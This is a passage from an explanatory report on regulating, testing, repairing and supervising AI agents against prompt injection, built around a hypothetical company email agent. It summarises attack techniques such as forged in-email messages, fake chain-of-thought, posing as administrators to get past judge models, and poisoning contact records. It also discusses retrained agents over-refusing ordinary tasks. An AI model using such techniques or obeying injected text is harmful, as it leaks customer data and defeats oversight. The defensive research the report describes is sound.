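*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't mention prompt injection by name or specify how often to test for it.

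Providers must also monitor these systems after sale. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires a written plan for collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk. The data must let providers judge whether the system still complies, including with the security requirements. The Commission is due to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, which may clarify the expected timing.

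Deployers have lighter duties. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think normal use presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. The article does not require them to attack the system or rerun security tests.

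Deployers that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. That may be too short for a security investigation. In the earlier example of quarterly tests, one in four weaknesses went undetected for more than 180 days, by which time the company might have deleted the evidence of the first theft. The company should keep security records for longer than its tests are likely to take to find a weakness, unless data-protection law prevents it.

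None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Parliament gives the new dates in its summary:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026.
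- AI systems that serve as safety components in products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027.

#### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause harm on a very large scale. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and secure both the models and the equipment that runs them. The Act's introductory recitals call for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on sale, and for continuous risk assessment afterwards, but again they set no interval.

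The Omnibus did not postpone these duties. The EU's AI Office can enforce the rules for new general-purpose models from 2026 and for existing ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

Providers can use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance, although signing it isn't conclusive proof. The code is much more specific about timing than the Act:

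- Providers run light, often automated evaluations at trigger points that they define themselves, for example by time, amount of training or number of users.
- They carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on sale. They repeat it when an event has seriously undermined their reasons for considering the risk acceptable, though they can reuse the parts that still hold.
- If the event is a deliberate change to the model, they finish the new assessment before they release the change.
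- They send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is at least as safe as a model that has already been through the process.
- They review their overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt it.

The yearly review examines the provider's procedures and whether staff follow them, so it shouldn't be mistaken for a yearly attack test. For attacks on the provider's own networks, the code asks for "frequent" red teaming and, where in-house expertise is inadequate, "regular" outside reviews. It leaves both words undefined. (Laws that require an independent auditor come up later, with the choice of outside specialists.)

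The European Commission notes that the safety and security chapter applies to only a few providers. It covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A provider could comply with the whole chapter without testing whether the company's email agent will send out Northgate's contract.

### Standards with fixed intervals

Older security rules, written for conventional computer systems, set minimum testing frequencies. PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires a penetration test at least every 12 months and after any significant change, along with vulnerability scans at least every three months. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their important functions at least once a year. Larger firms selected by their regulators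 must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems. This must happen at least every three years, though the regulator can change that interval.

These rules require tests both on set dates and after certain events, and they pair frequent light tests with rare deep ones. That pattern makes sense for AI systems too, but the intervals are harder to transfer. A bank's payment software usually changes when the bank changes it, whereas a provider can change a hosted model at any time and attackers can improve their emails within an afternoon. An email agent could meet a yearly testing requirement and still have a weakness for many months.

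Standards bodies that deal with AI have mostly avoided setting fixed intervals for reassessment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its AI Risk Management Framework, asks organisations to decide how often to review their risks. The European baseline for AI security, ETSI EN 304 223, which grew out of a British government code of practice, also sets no interval, but it asks developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It also encourages developers to help the organisations that run their systems prepare for model changes, for example by giving them early access.

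### How often organisations retest in practice

A few published cases show that frequent testing is feasible. The quality gate described in the previous section averaged more than one evaluation run a day. Dziemian and colleagues planned to update their prompt-injection competition every quarter, and the organisers have since held rounds more often. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, sells AI security services and benefits from the publicity, but the dates of the rounds are easy to check.

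These projects are the work of testing specialists, so they are a poor guide to what a typical company does when it gives an AI agent access to its email. How often such companies retest remains unclear. The EU rules won't help much either, because the code's six-monthly reports come from a few large providers and go to the AI Office, and ordinary deployers don't have to publish their test dates.

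Anyone who relies on a survey to fill this gap should check who paid for it and what counted as a test. A company that sells continuous testing benefits from a finding that most businesses test too rarely. "We test our AI every month" could mean anything from an automated scan of a chatbot to an adaptive attack on the whole system. Better evidence would be the dates of the last few tests, the changes made between them and the share of changes that went live untested.

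### A year of tests for the email agent

The company with the email agent could combine these ideas, using the 550 runs from the previous section's release gate as its stored tests. Of those runs, 300 are attacks.

| When | Test | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Each minor change, such as an edit to the instructions | Stored tests | 550 runs |
| Each major change, such as a new model, tool or permission | Stored tests and the usual adaptive attacker | Up to 1,550 runs |
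| Every week | Stored tests | 550 runs |
| March, June, September and December | Adaptive test with the strongest attacking model the company can get | 20 scenarios, up to 200 tries each |
| January | Deep assessment | Two people for 20 working days |

With 24 minor and 6 major changes, the company would make at most 67,100 automated runs in the year, costing about $3,400 at an assumed five cents each. The deep assessment takes 40 working days of skilled labour and will cost far more, so cutting the weekly runs would save little.

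The company runs the deep assessment in January so it can add the findings to the stored tests for the rest of the year. In each quarterly test, it also repeats some scenarios with the previous quarter's attacker, to tell whether worse results come from a weaker agent or a stronger attacker.

#### Reading the weekly results

A successful attack in a weekly run reveals a real weakness, but it doesn't necessarily mean anything has changed. If the true attack success rate is a steady 0.1%, about 13 weeks of the year will have at least one success among the 300 attack runs. After each success, an engineer should read the log and repeat the email 50 times to see how reliably it works.

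To find out whether the success rate has risen, the company has to combine results from several weeks. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes 765 runs, or three weeks of testing, on each side of a change. The weekly test therefore reveals a large failure within days but a small deterioration only after about a month.

#### Bringing a test forward

Suppose the provider announces in April that it will withdraw the agent's current model on 31 May. The company moves its adaptive test from June to early May so that it can run the test on both the old model and the replacement and compare the results.

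In July, researchers publish a way to disguise part of an email as a separate message from another customer. The company writes ten such emails the same week and runs each one five times. If none succeeds, it adds them to the stored tests and keeps the September date. If any succeeds, it runs the adaptive attacker on that technique immediately.

In August, a customer reports receiving someone else's invoice. The company stops the agent from sending attachments, saves the logs and tries to reproduce the error. Even if an ordinary software fault caused the error, the agent's permissions allowed it to send the wrong file, so the company reruns every test in which an attacker tries to get another customer's data.

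In October, the sales department wants the agent to browse the web and issue refunds. These tools would let attackers reach the agent through any web page and take money as well as data, so January's assessment no longer covers the most serious risks. The company brings the next deep assessment forward and keeps both tools off until it is complete.

An early test can replace the next scheduled one only if it tests the same things in the same depth. The May test on both models can replace the one in June, but the July test of a single technique can't replace September's because it leaves all the other ways into the mailbox untested.

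## Repairing the system and retraining the model after a failed test

When a test attack by email succeeds, the quickest repair is a filter that blocks that one email, but an attacker can get past it by rewording a sentence. The company has to find out why the attack worked before it can make a lasting repair.

Suppose the June test of the email agent turns up an email with a passage laid out as a second message, in which Northgate appears to ask for its own contract. The agent sends the contract to the attacker. The company could then work in this order:

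1. Reproduce the failure. An engineer runs the same email 50 times on a copy of the system, with the same model version, instructions, filters and documents. If the contract goes out in 20 of the 50 runs, the company has a rate to compare the repaired version with. If it never goes out, the attack may still be real but rare, so the engineer keeps the log and leaves the case open.
2. Limit the damage. The company stops the agent from sending attachments, replaces any passwords the agent could read and searches old logs for similar emails. If a real attacker has already used the method, this step comes first. Going back to the previous version helps only if that version withstands the attack.
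3. Find the layer responsible.
4. Repair it.
5. Retest with the original email, variants of it and harmless tasks.
6. Add the attack and some of its variants to the regression suite.

The third step is harder than it sounds, because an attack that succeeds has usually passed several layers.

| Layer | What happened | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming filter | It passed the email, which contained no suspicious orders | Retrain the filter on forged messages |
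| Model | It treated the passage as a message from Northgate | Mark where each message begins and ends, or have the provider retrain the model |
| Search tool | It opened Northgate's file, as the agent's account allows | Open only the verified sender's file |
| Outgoing mail | No rule compared the attachment with the recipient | Block attachments from another customer's file |

The engineer can try each repair separately and rerun the test with the same email. A retrained filter might stop this forgery but miss the next one. A restricted search tool would stop every attempt to get another customer's file by email, whatever story the attacker tells, so it is the better repair even though the filter failed first.

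For the retest, the engineer moves the forged message into an attachment or old correspondence, changes the customer, and asks for the contract's contents in the body of the reply instead of as a file. The adaptive attacker should also get a description of the repair. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, such a description made the attacker more successful against MELON.

### Repairs for deployers and repairs for providers

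The company can change its permissions, tools, instructions and filters within days. To have a closed model repaired, it sends the provider the email, the model version and the success rate, and the provider decides whether and when to act. A company that bought a finished product can switch features off, restrict the data it connects and press the supplier for a fix. A deployer that runs an open model on its own servers can retrain it, but then also has to do the provider's work.

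Some repairs require access that only a provider has. For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. These classifiers focus on sensitive subjects, so they probably wouldn't react to an agent mailing a contract. Providers can also search for weaknesses on a scale few customers could afford. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that can get a model to give many kinds of forbidden answer.

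### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

The provider repairs the model itself mainly through adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacks so that it learns to resist them. This requires a steady supply of new attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it produced attacks against the agent in its Atlas browser.

The attacker was a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. It could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on the draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could use this record to revise the draft, and repeat the process several times. Outsiders don't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI expected its attacker to find weaknesses before criminals did. Some of the attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

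OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent on the attacks that still worked, and released one to all Atlas users. Its engineers also used the records to improve monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards outside the model. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same process. The announcement gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how well the method worked.

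### GPT-Red and its defenders

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a larger version of this idea and does give results. GPT-Red is the automated attacker that outdid human testers in a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. OpenAI trained it together with a varied group of defending models. In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controlled one part of what a defender read, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. GPT-Red earned a reward if its attack succeeded, and the defender earned one if it resisted the attack and finished its original task. A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could have won by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

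The defenders in this contest were separate from the models OpenAI sells. After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write injections to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had supplied attacks for each production model since GPT-5.3.

OpenAI reports these results:

- An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which, as the name suggests, imitate the model's own reasoning. They succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.
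- GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which do not arrive through outside content such as a web page.
- On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.
- On several tests of indirect injection through developer tools and web browsing, it scored above 97%.

Training attackers and defenders together can be difficult. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that other groups found one popular reinforcement-learning method unstable when they used it for this.

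#### Resistance to a familiar attacker

The 0.05% figure measures how well Sol resists the attacker that helped to train it. OpenAI used new scenarios when it measured GPT-Red's success rates over time, but GPT-Red may use the same techniques in a new scenario. If GPT-Red never uses a certain trick, Sol gets no practice against it during training, and the test can't reveal that weakness. GPT-Red had also finished training before GPT-5.6 began to train on its attacks. GPT-Red could still revise an attack after a failure, but it had not learned from long practice against Sol. A fairer test would train a new attacker against the finished model.

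Sol improved much less against attacks from another source. When Anthropic ran the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts about a fifth of the time, almost as often as against GPT-5.5. Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI, and its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure for direct injections because the benchmark uses indirect ones. But it suggests that a large improvement against GPT-Red doesn't necessarily carry over to other attacks.

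The email agent mostly faces indirect injections. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that a later model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If this news report is right, about 1 in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. A deployer that quoted only the direct-injection figure would badly understate its risk.

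### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on a larger number of successful attacks makes a model more secure. It used two published attack tools based on reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

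The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three attacks that weren't used in training. Two of these attacks were adaptive and had about 250 attempts per task. The researchers reported the success rate of the most effective attack on each copy, which was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the other.

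They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour. They also trained copies on attacks from PIPETTE's own attack tool. Each cell below gives the worst-case attack success rate, then the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the model completed when not under attack. Before training, Qwen completed 61.9% of these tasks and Llama 40.2%.

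| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% / 54.6% | 47.5% / 60.8% | 20.0% / 59.8% |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% / 49.5% | 12.5% / 53.6% | 2.5% / 58.8% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 25.8% | 10.0% / 35.1% |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% / 15.5% | 20.0% / 16.5% | 5.0% / 29.9% |

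PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks out of 40. Chance would produce even the largest gap, 19 tasks against 11, in roughly one comparison in ten. Help Net Security reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The study is therefore good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse. PIPETTE's own collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen, and gave the best protection.

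#### Variety of technique

He and colleagues think this happens because attack tools tend to reuse one successful trick in different words. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

To check this, the researchers used a language model to identify the technique behind each attack. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the techniques in each collection explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in its run. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60. It gives its attack tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that the attacks found earlier don't explain. The collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks, so variety may not account for the whole improvement.

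Few tools explicitly aim for a variety of attacks. *AutoPI* notes that most earlier injection tools aim for a high success rate with few attempts. A company whose supplier claims to have trained on thousands of successful attacks should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

The complete PIPETTE system also changes the defender's training. The table shows how often the stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded on the same 40 tasks.

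| Model | No added training | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

Earlier studies had reported near-zero success rates for static attacks against both Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. PIPETTE did better than either, but its test was fairly easy. The attacker was a small model with four billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. A stronger attacker with a description of the defence might succeed more often.

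### Refused work and unfinished tasks

Adversarial training can make an agent worse at its job. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed 15 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 39 before. He and colleagues suggest that a retrained agent may abandon a task whenever the material contains anything phrased as a command, even when there is no attack. The email agent would then ignore a customer who wrote "send me my invoice by Friday".

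The reward in ordinary reinforcement learning can contribute to this. The model gets one point if it finishes the user's task without obeying the attacker, and nothing otherwise. An agent that resists the attack but gives up halfway scores the same as one that sends out the contract, so the score doesn't indicate what the model did right. PIPETTE gives feedback on each word of the model's response. It compares how likely the word would be after an instruction to ignore the injection and after an instruction to obey it, and rewards words that are more likely after the first. With this method, Qwen completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks and Llama 41.2%, both slightly more than before any training. But under one adaptive attack, Qwen3.6 completed fewer tasks after the training, falling from 97.5% to 87.5%.

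OpenAI says GPT-Red's attacks made its models more robust without affecting their normal abilities or making them refuse legitimate requests. It tested for both, but its announcement gives no figures.

Filters have a different drawback, which appears mainly during an attack. He and colleagues found that Qwen completed 63.9% of ordinary tasks behind the filter PIGuard, slightly more than without it. Under static attacks, the share averaged 33.8% with the filter and 44.5% without it, because PIGuard discards the whole document when it finds something suspicious. An attacker who can add a line to a shared document may therefore be able to stop the agent from reading it, even if the injection itself fails.

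### Forgetting earlier attacks

When a provider retrains a model on new attacks, the model may lose some of its resistance to old ones. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) studied this by training small open models on nine kinds of injection in turn. They measured a model's resistance to each kind immediately after training it on that kind and again at the end of the series. The average change shows how much the model has forgotten.

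Direct preference optimisation is a common method that trains a model on stored pairs of good and bad answers. With this method, average resistance to the earlier attacks had fallen by 23 percentage points by the end, even though training still included some old examples.

COPA trains the model on its own fresh answers and mixes old attacks into each new round, favoring those the model currently handles worst. Resistance to earlier attacks rose by about 3 points over the series, and attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the researchers chose the old attacks at random.

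The experiment used models with seven or eight billion parameters that answered text prompts and had no tools. It shows that forgetting can happen, but not how much occurs in a large commercial model. A deployer cannot see which old attacks its provider kept in the training data, but it can check whether old attacks work again by running its archived ones, including those it retired from the main suite, on every retrained model.

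### A guardrail that the maker updates in production

A guardrail is usually a much smaller model than the one it protects, so its owner can retrain it more often. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for retraining a guardrail at the Chinese security company Sangfor. The guardrail screens conversations for jailbreaks and harmful content, not prompt injection, but the company's process for managing each repair would also suit an injection filter.

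1. Staff confirm that the guardrail has missed a new kind of threat and supply at least 30 examples.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless ones closely resemble the threat.
3. Software checks the examples and runs them through the current guardrail. It keeps all those that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and some that it gets right.
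4. The system trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the selected examples from every round so far. If the result is bad, Sangfor can discard it and keep the old version.
5. A release rule decides what happens next. It uses F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the guardrail misses harmful text and also when it blocks harmless text. The new version goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Below 90, the system writes new training examples. In other cases, it gives the model a further round of corrective training.

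A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The system tried and failed twice to fix the problem before staff took over.

The third step matters because a repair based only on failures can overcorrect the guardrail. Sangfor's original guardrail wrongly blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play requests. Training on a mixture that included some easy examples reduced this to 1.7% and brought the F1 score to 98.4. Without the easy examples, the F1 score was 89.4.

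The release rule compares each version only with the one just before it, so small losses on an old threat could add up from round to round. That didn't happen over the six rounds in the study, where the score for the first threat was 96.7 when Sangfor added it and 96.2 at the end. A company that copies the rule should still set a fixed minimum score for each old threat.

Learning from live traffic could also let attackers feed misleading examples into the training data. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly for this reason. Several of them work for Sangfor, and their main tests use the company's own traffic. They have published the test sets so that others can check them.

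### Limits outside the model

All of these repairs make a model better at telling an attack from legitimate text. Another approach is to restrict what can happen when the model gets it wrong.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the April 2026 study in which only an output check stopped the attacks, compared nine configurations of a chatbot. The chatbot's standing instructions contained three secrets, such as an access code. An adaptive attacker posed as a user and made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds.

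| Defence | Round in which the attacker obtained most or all of the secrets |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming text | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| A stated order of priority for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Never |
| All of these together | Never |

The two remaining configurations were a chatbot with no defence, which failed almost at once, and one with every defence except the output filter. The output filter was ordinary program code that blocked any reply containing part of the chatbot's instructions. The researchers ran each of the two successful configurations three more times for 500 rounds and found no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

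The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' scoring program detected leaks in much the same way as the filter did, by searching for exact text. If the attacker had persuaded the chatbot to spell a secret backwards, the filter would have missed it and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The researchers acknowledge that both programs miss paraphrases and encoded text. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing the paper recommends.

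The other defences also limited the damage when combined, although each had failed on its own. With all of them in place but no output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but even the highest-scoring attack scored too low to have revealed any of the three secrets.

#### Known secrets and disputed actions

A program can easily detect an access code because the code is a fixed string that should never appear in any reply. It can't detect a leak of Northgate's contract from the text alone, because the contract can properly be sent to Northgate but not to a stranger. The program would also need to establish who is asking and whether that person has a right to the file.

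The company can often replace this judgement with a question its records can answer.

| Judgement by the model | Check by ordinary software |
|---|---|
| Is this email an attempt to steal a contract? | Does the recipient's address appear in the record of the customer whose file is attached? |
| Does this customer deserve a refund? | Is the refund no larger than the payment, and does it go back to the same card? |
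| Is this web address safe to open? | Is the address on the approved list? |

The wording of an email cannot change a rule enforced by software, but the rule may be too loose. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine, built by the company Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed. If software enforced that minimum, the check worked as intended, but a minimum based on each item's cost would have prevented the loss.

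Restrictions outside the model can also stop an agent from completing useful tasks. In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance, cut the average success rate of static attacks on Qwen from 33.3% to 1.7%. But the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 61.9% to 57.7%, and the share completed under attack fell from 44.5% to 37.1%. An agent with a fixed plan struggles when the next step depends on what a document contains.

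### Recurring failures in NVIDIA's tests

NVIDIA's testing team spent six months attacking AI agents, mostly ones that staff used through a chat window. The company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four recurring failures.

| Failure | What the testers could do | Recommended repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internal network could use an agent that held one person's credentials | Misuse the credentials and often copy them | Limit each agent to named users and match its permissions to theirs |
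| The agent's tools could run any code | Take over the environment in which the agent ran | Avoid command-line tools, or allow a few commands in an isolated environment |
| The agent could connect to any outside address | Send data out and control the machine directly | Block all connections except those on a short list |
| The agent could read passwords and access keys | Extract them through the chat | Keep them in a separate store and issue short-lived, limited ones |

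A deployer can make all four repairs without the provider's help, but the defence the testers encountered most often was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. They often got past it by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system.

Even a list of approved commands can fail to stop an attack. A programming agent needs to install software packages and run tests, so a judge tends to approve both. If an attacker controls the package or the test file, the approved command will run the attacker's code. An agent that can only write files may be just as dangerous, because another program may later execute a file it wrote.

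A repair can also leave another route of attack open. When an agent's network connections were restricted, NVIDIA's testers had to work more slowly through the agent itself, but they still obtained passwords by coaxing it to print them in the chat. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents its team tested or how often each failure occurred, so the list shows what to check first, not how common the problems are.

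### The cost of a repair to the email agent

Suppose the company blocks any attachment from a customer's file unless the recipient's address appears in that customer's record. The original email and all its variants that ask for an attachment now fail. The variant that asks for the contract's contents in the body of the reply still works, so the company also restricts the search tool to the verified sender's file.

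Some legitimate work stops too. If the agent sends 1,000 attachments a week and 40 of them go to accountants or lawyers whose addresses aren't on record, an employee has to review those 40. At three minutes each, the reviews take two hours a week, and the customers wait longer for their documents. The company can reduce the number of reviews by adding trusted addresses to its records.

Those records then become a target. If the agent can update contact details, an attacker can send one email asking it to add a new address for Northgate and a second, from that address, asking for the contract. Both new checks would approve the request. The company therefore has to remove the agent's permission to change addresses, and it adds the two-email attack to the regression suite.

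## Training staff who build, use and supervise AI systems

The repaired email agent now depends partly on an employee who reviews about 40 attachments a week. If that employee approves the wrong one, Northgate's contract still leaves the company. There is almost no direct evidence that training, the usual answer to this kind of risk, helps people stop a prompt injection.

### Skills for each group

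Developers have to limit the agent's permissions, write test cases for each entry point and act on the results of the regression suite. They also decide what an approver sees before an action goes ahead, which may matter more than any training the approver receives.

Users give the agent its tasks, and approvers confirm its actions. In a small company they are often the same people. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need. It also advises them to give the agent narrow tasks, because a broad instruction to read the inbox and do whatever is necessary makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. Users should check what information an action will share before they confirm it. Approvers also need to know how to refuse a request and whom to report it to.

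Internal testers have to keep up with new attack methods. They can practise on a copy of the email agent by trying each of the strategies that Dziemian and colleagues catalogued from their competition. Participants faked earlier messages from the user, gave a professional reason for the harmful step, or hid a harmful command in a chain of harmless ones. Testers should also learn to run an automated attacker, since OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies against Atlas that had not appeared in the company's human red-team exercise or in outside reports.

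### How well people supervise agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that an attack had turned against them. Only 8.6% noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% felt confident that they could spot AI risks. IT specialists did worse in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. More than 90% of the people who perceived the risks said the experience had made them more cautious. This result is encouraging, but it is self-reported and doesn't show whether they make better decisions.

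Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured the decisions themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions injected into a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, then ask for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request itself seems wrong.

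The researchers recruited 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Malicious requests approved | Genuine requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
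| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect and links to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information, without any training, more than halved the share of malicious requests that people approved. A reviewer who checks 40 attachments a week would spend about 11 minutes a week longer with the fullest display than with the short description. The study was exploratory, and the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Real approvers will probably also pay less attention than the volunteers did, because they see far fewer malicious requests, perhaps one in a thousand rather than one in two.

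The number of approval requests also affects how well people supervise agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and some accepted that risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A training course would do little to fix either problem.

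In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. The defects were ordinary mistakes, not attacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing a web-browsing agent. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

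None of these studies compared trained approvers with untrained ones. The nearest well-studied case is training against phishing.

### Evidence from phishing training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation, which sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months. The organisation randomly divided them into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link in a simulated email saw a training page with either advice or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, the control group, they saw an ordinary error message.

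Trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking, a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

One reason is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though they may already have been more careful.

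All staff also took a yearly security course, so Ho and colleagues could check whether its effect wore off. The odds of clicking stayed practically the same as time passed, changing by a factor of 0.998 for every 30 days since the course (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000). This could mean either that the course had no effect or that its benefit never fades, and the organisation had no group without the course to compare against. A permanent benefit is unlikely, because earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes had returned to their old level four or five months after training.

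*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes 15 months of phishing tests on more than 14,000 employees of one company. Training people after they clicked on a test email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more vulnerable. But employees reported suspicious emails well enough to reveal new phishing campaigns quickly, and they kept reporting throughout the study.

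A smaller trial had a more favourable result. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment with 355 university students and staff, which Jensen and colleagues published in 2017. Some participants learned rules for recognising phishing, some received mindfulness training, and a control group received neither. The mindfulness training taught people to pause and think about what a message asks of them, and that group fell for fewer phishing emails than either of the others. The trial had only about 70 people in each of its five groups, so its estimate is much less precise than the San Diego trial's, but it suggests that a habit of pausing may help more than a list of warning signs.

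*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by Lain and colleagues, had similar results. According to Ho and colleagues, it found a small benefit from training, but emails that merely warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. The benefit may therefore come more from being reminded than from what the training teaches. The evidence doesn't rule out a larger effect from a much better course, but a company that buys a standard one should expect a small effect.

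### What carries over to approving an agent's actions

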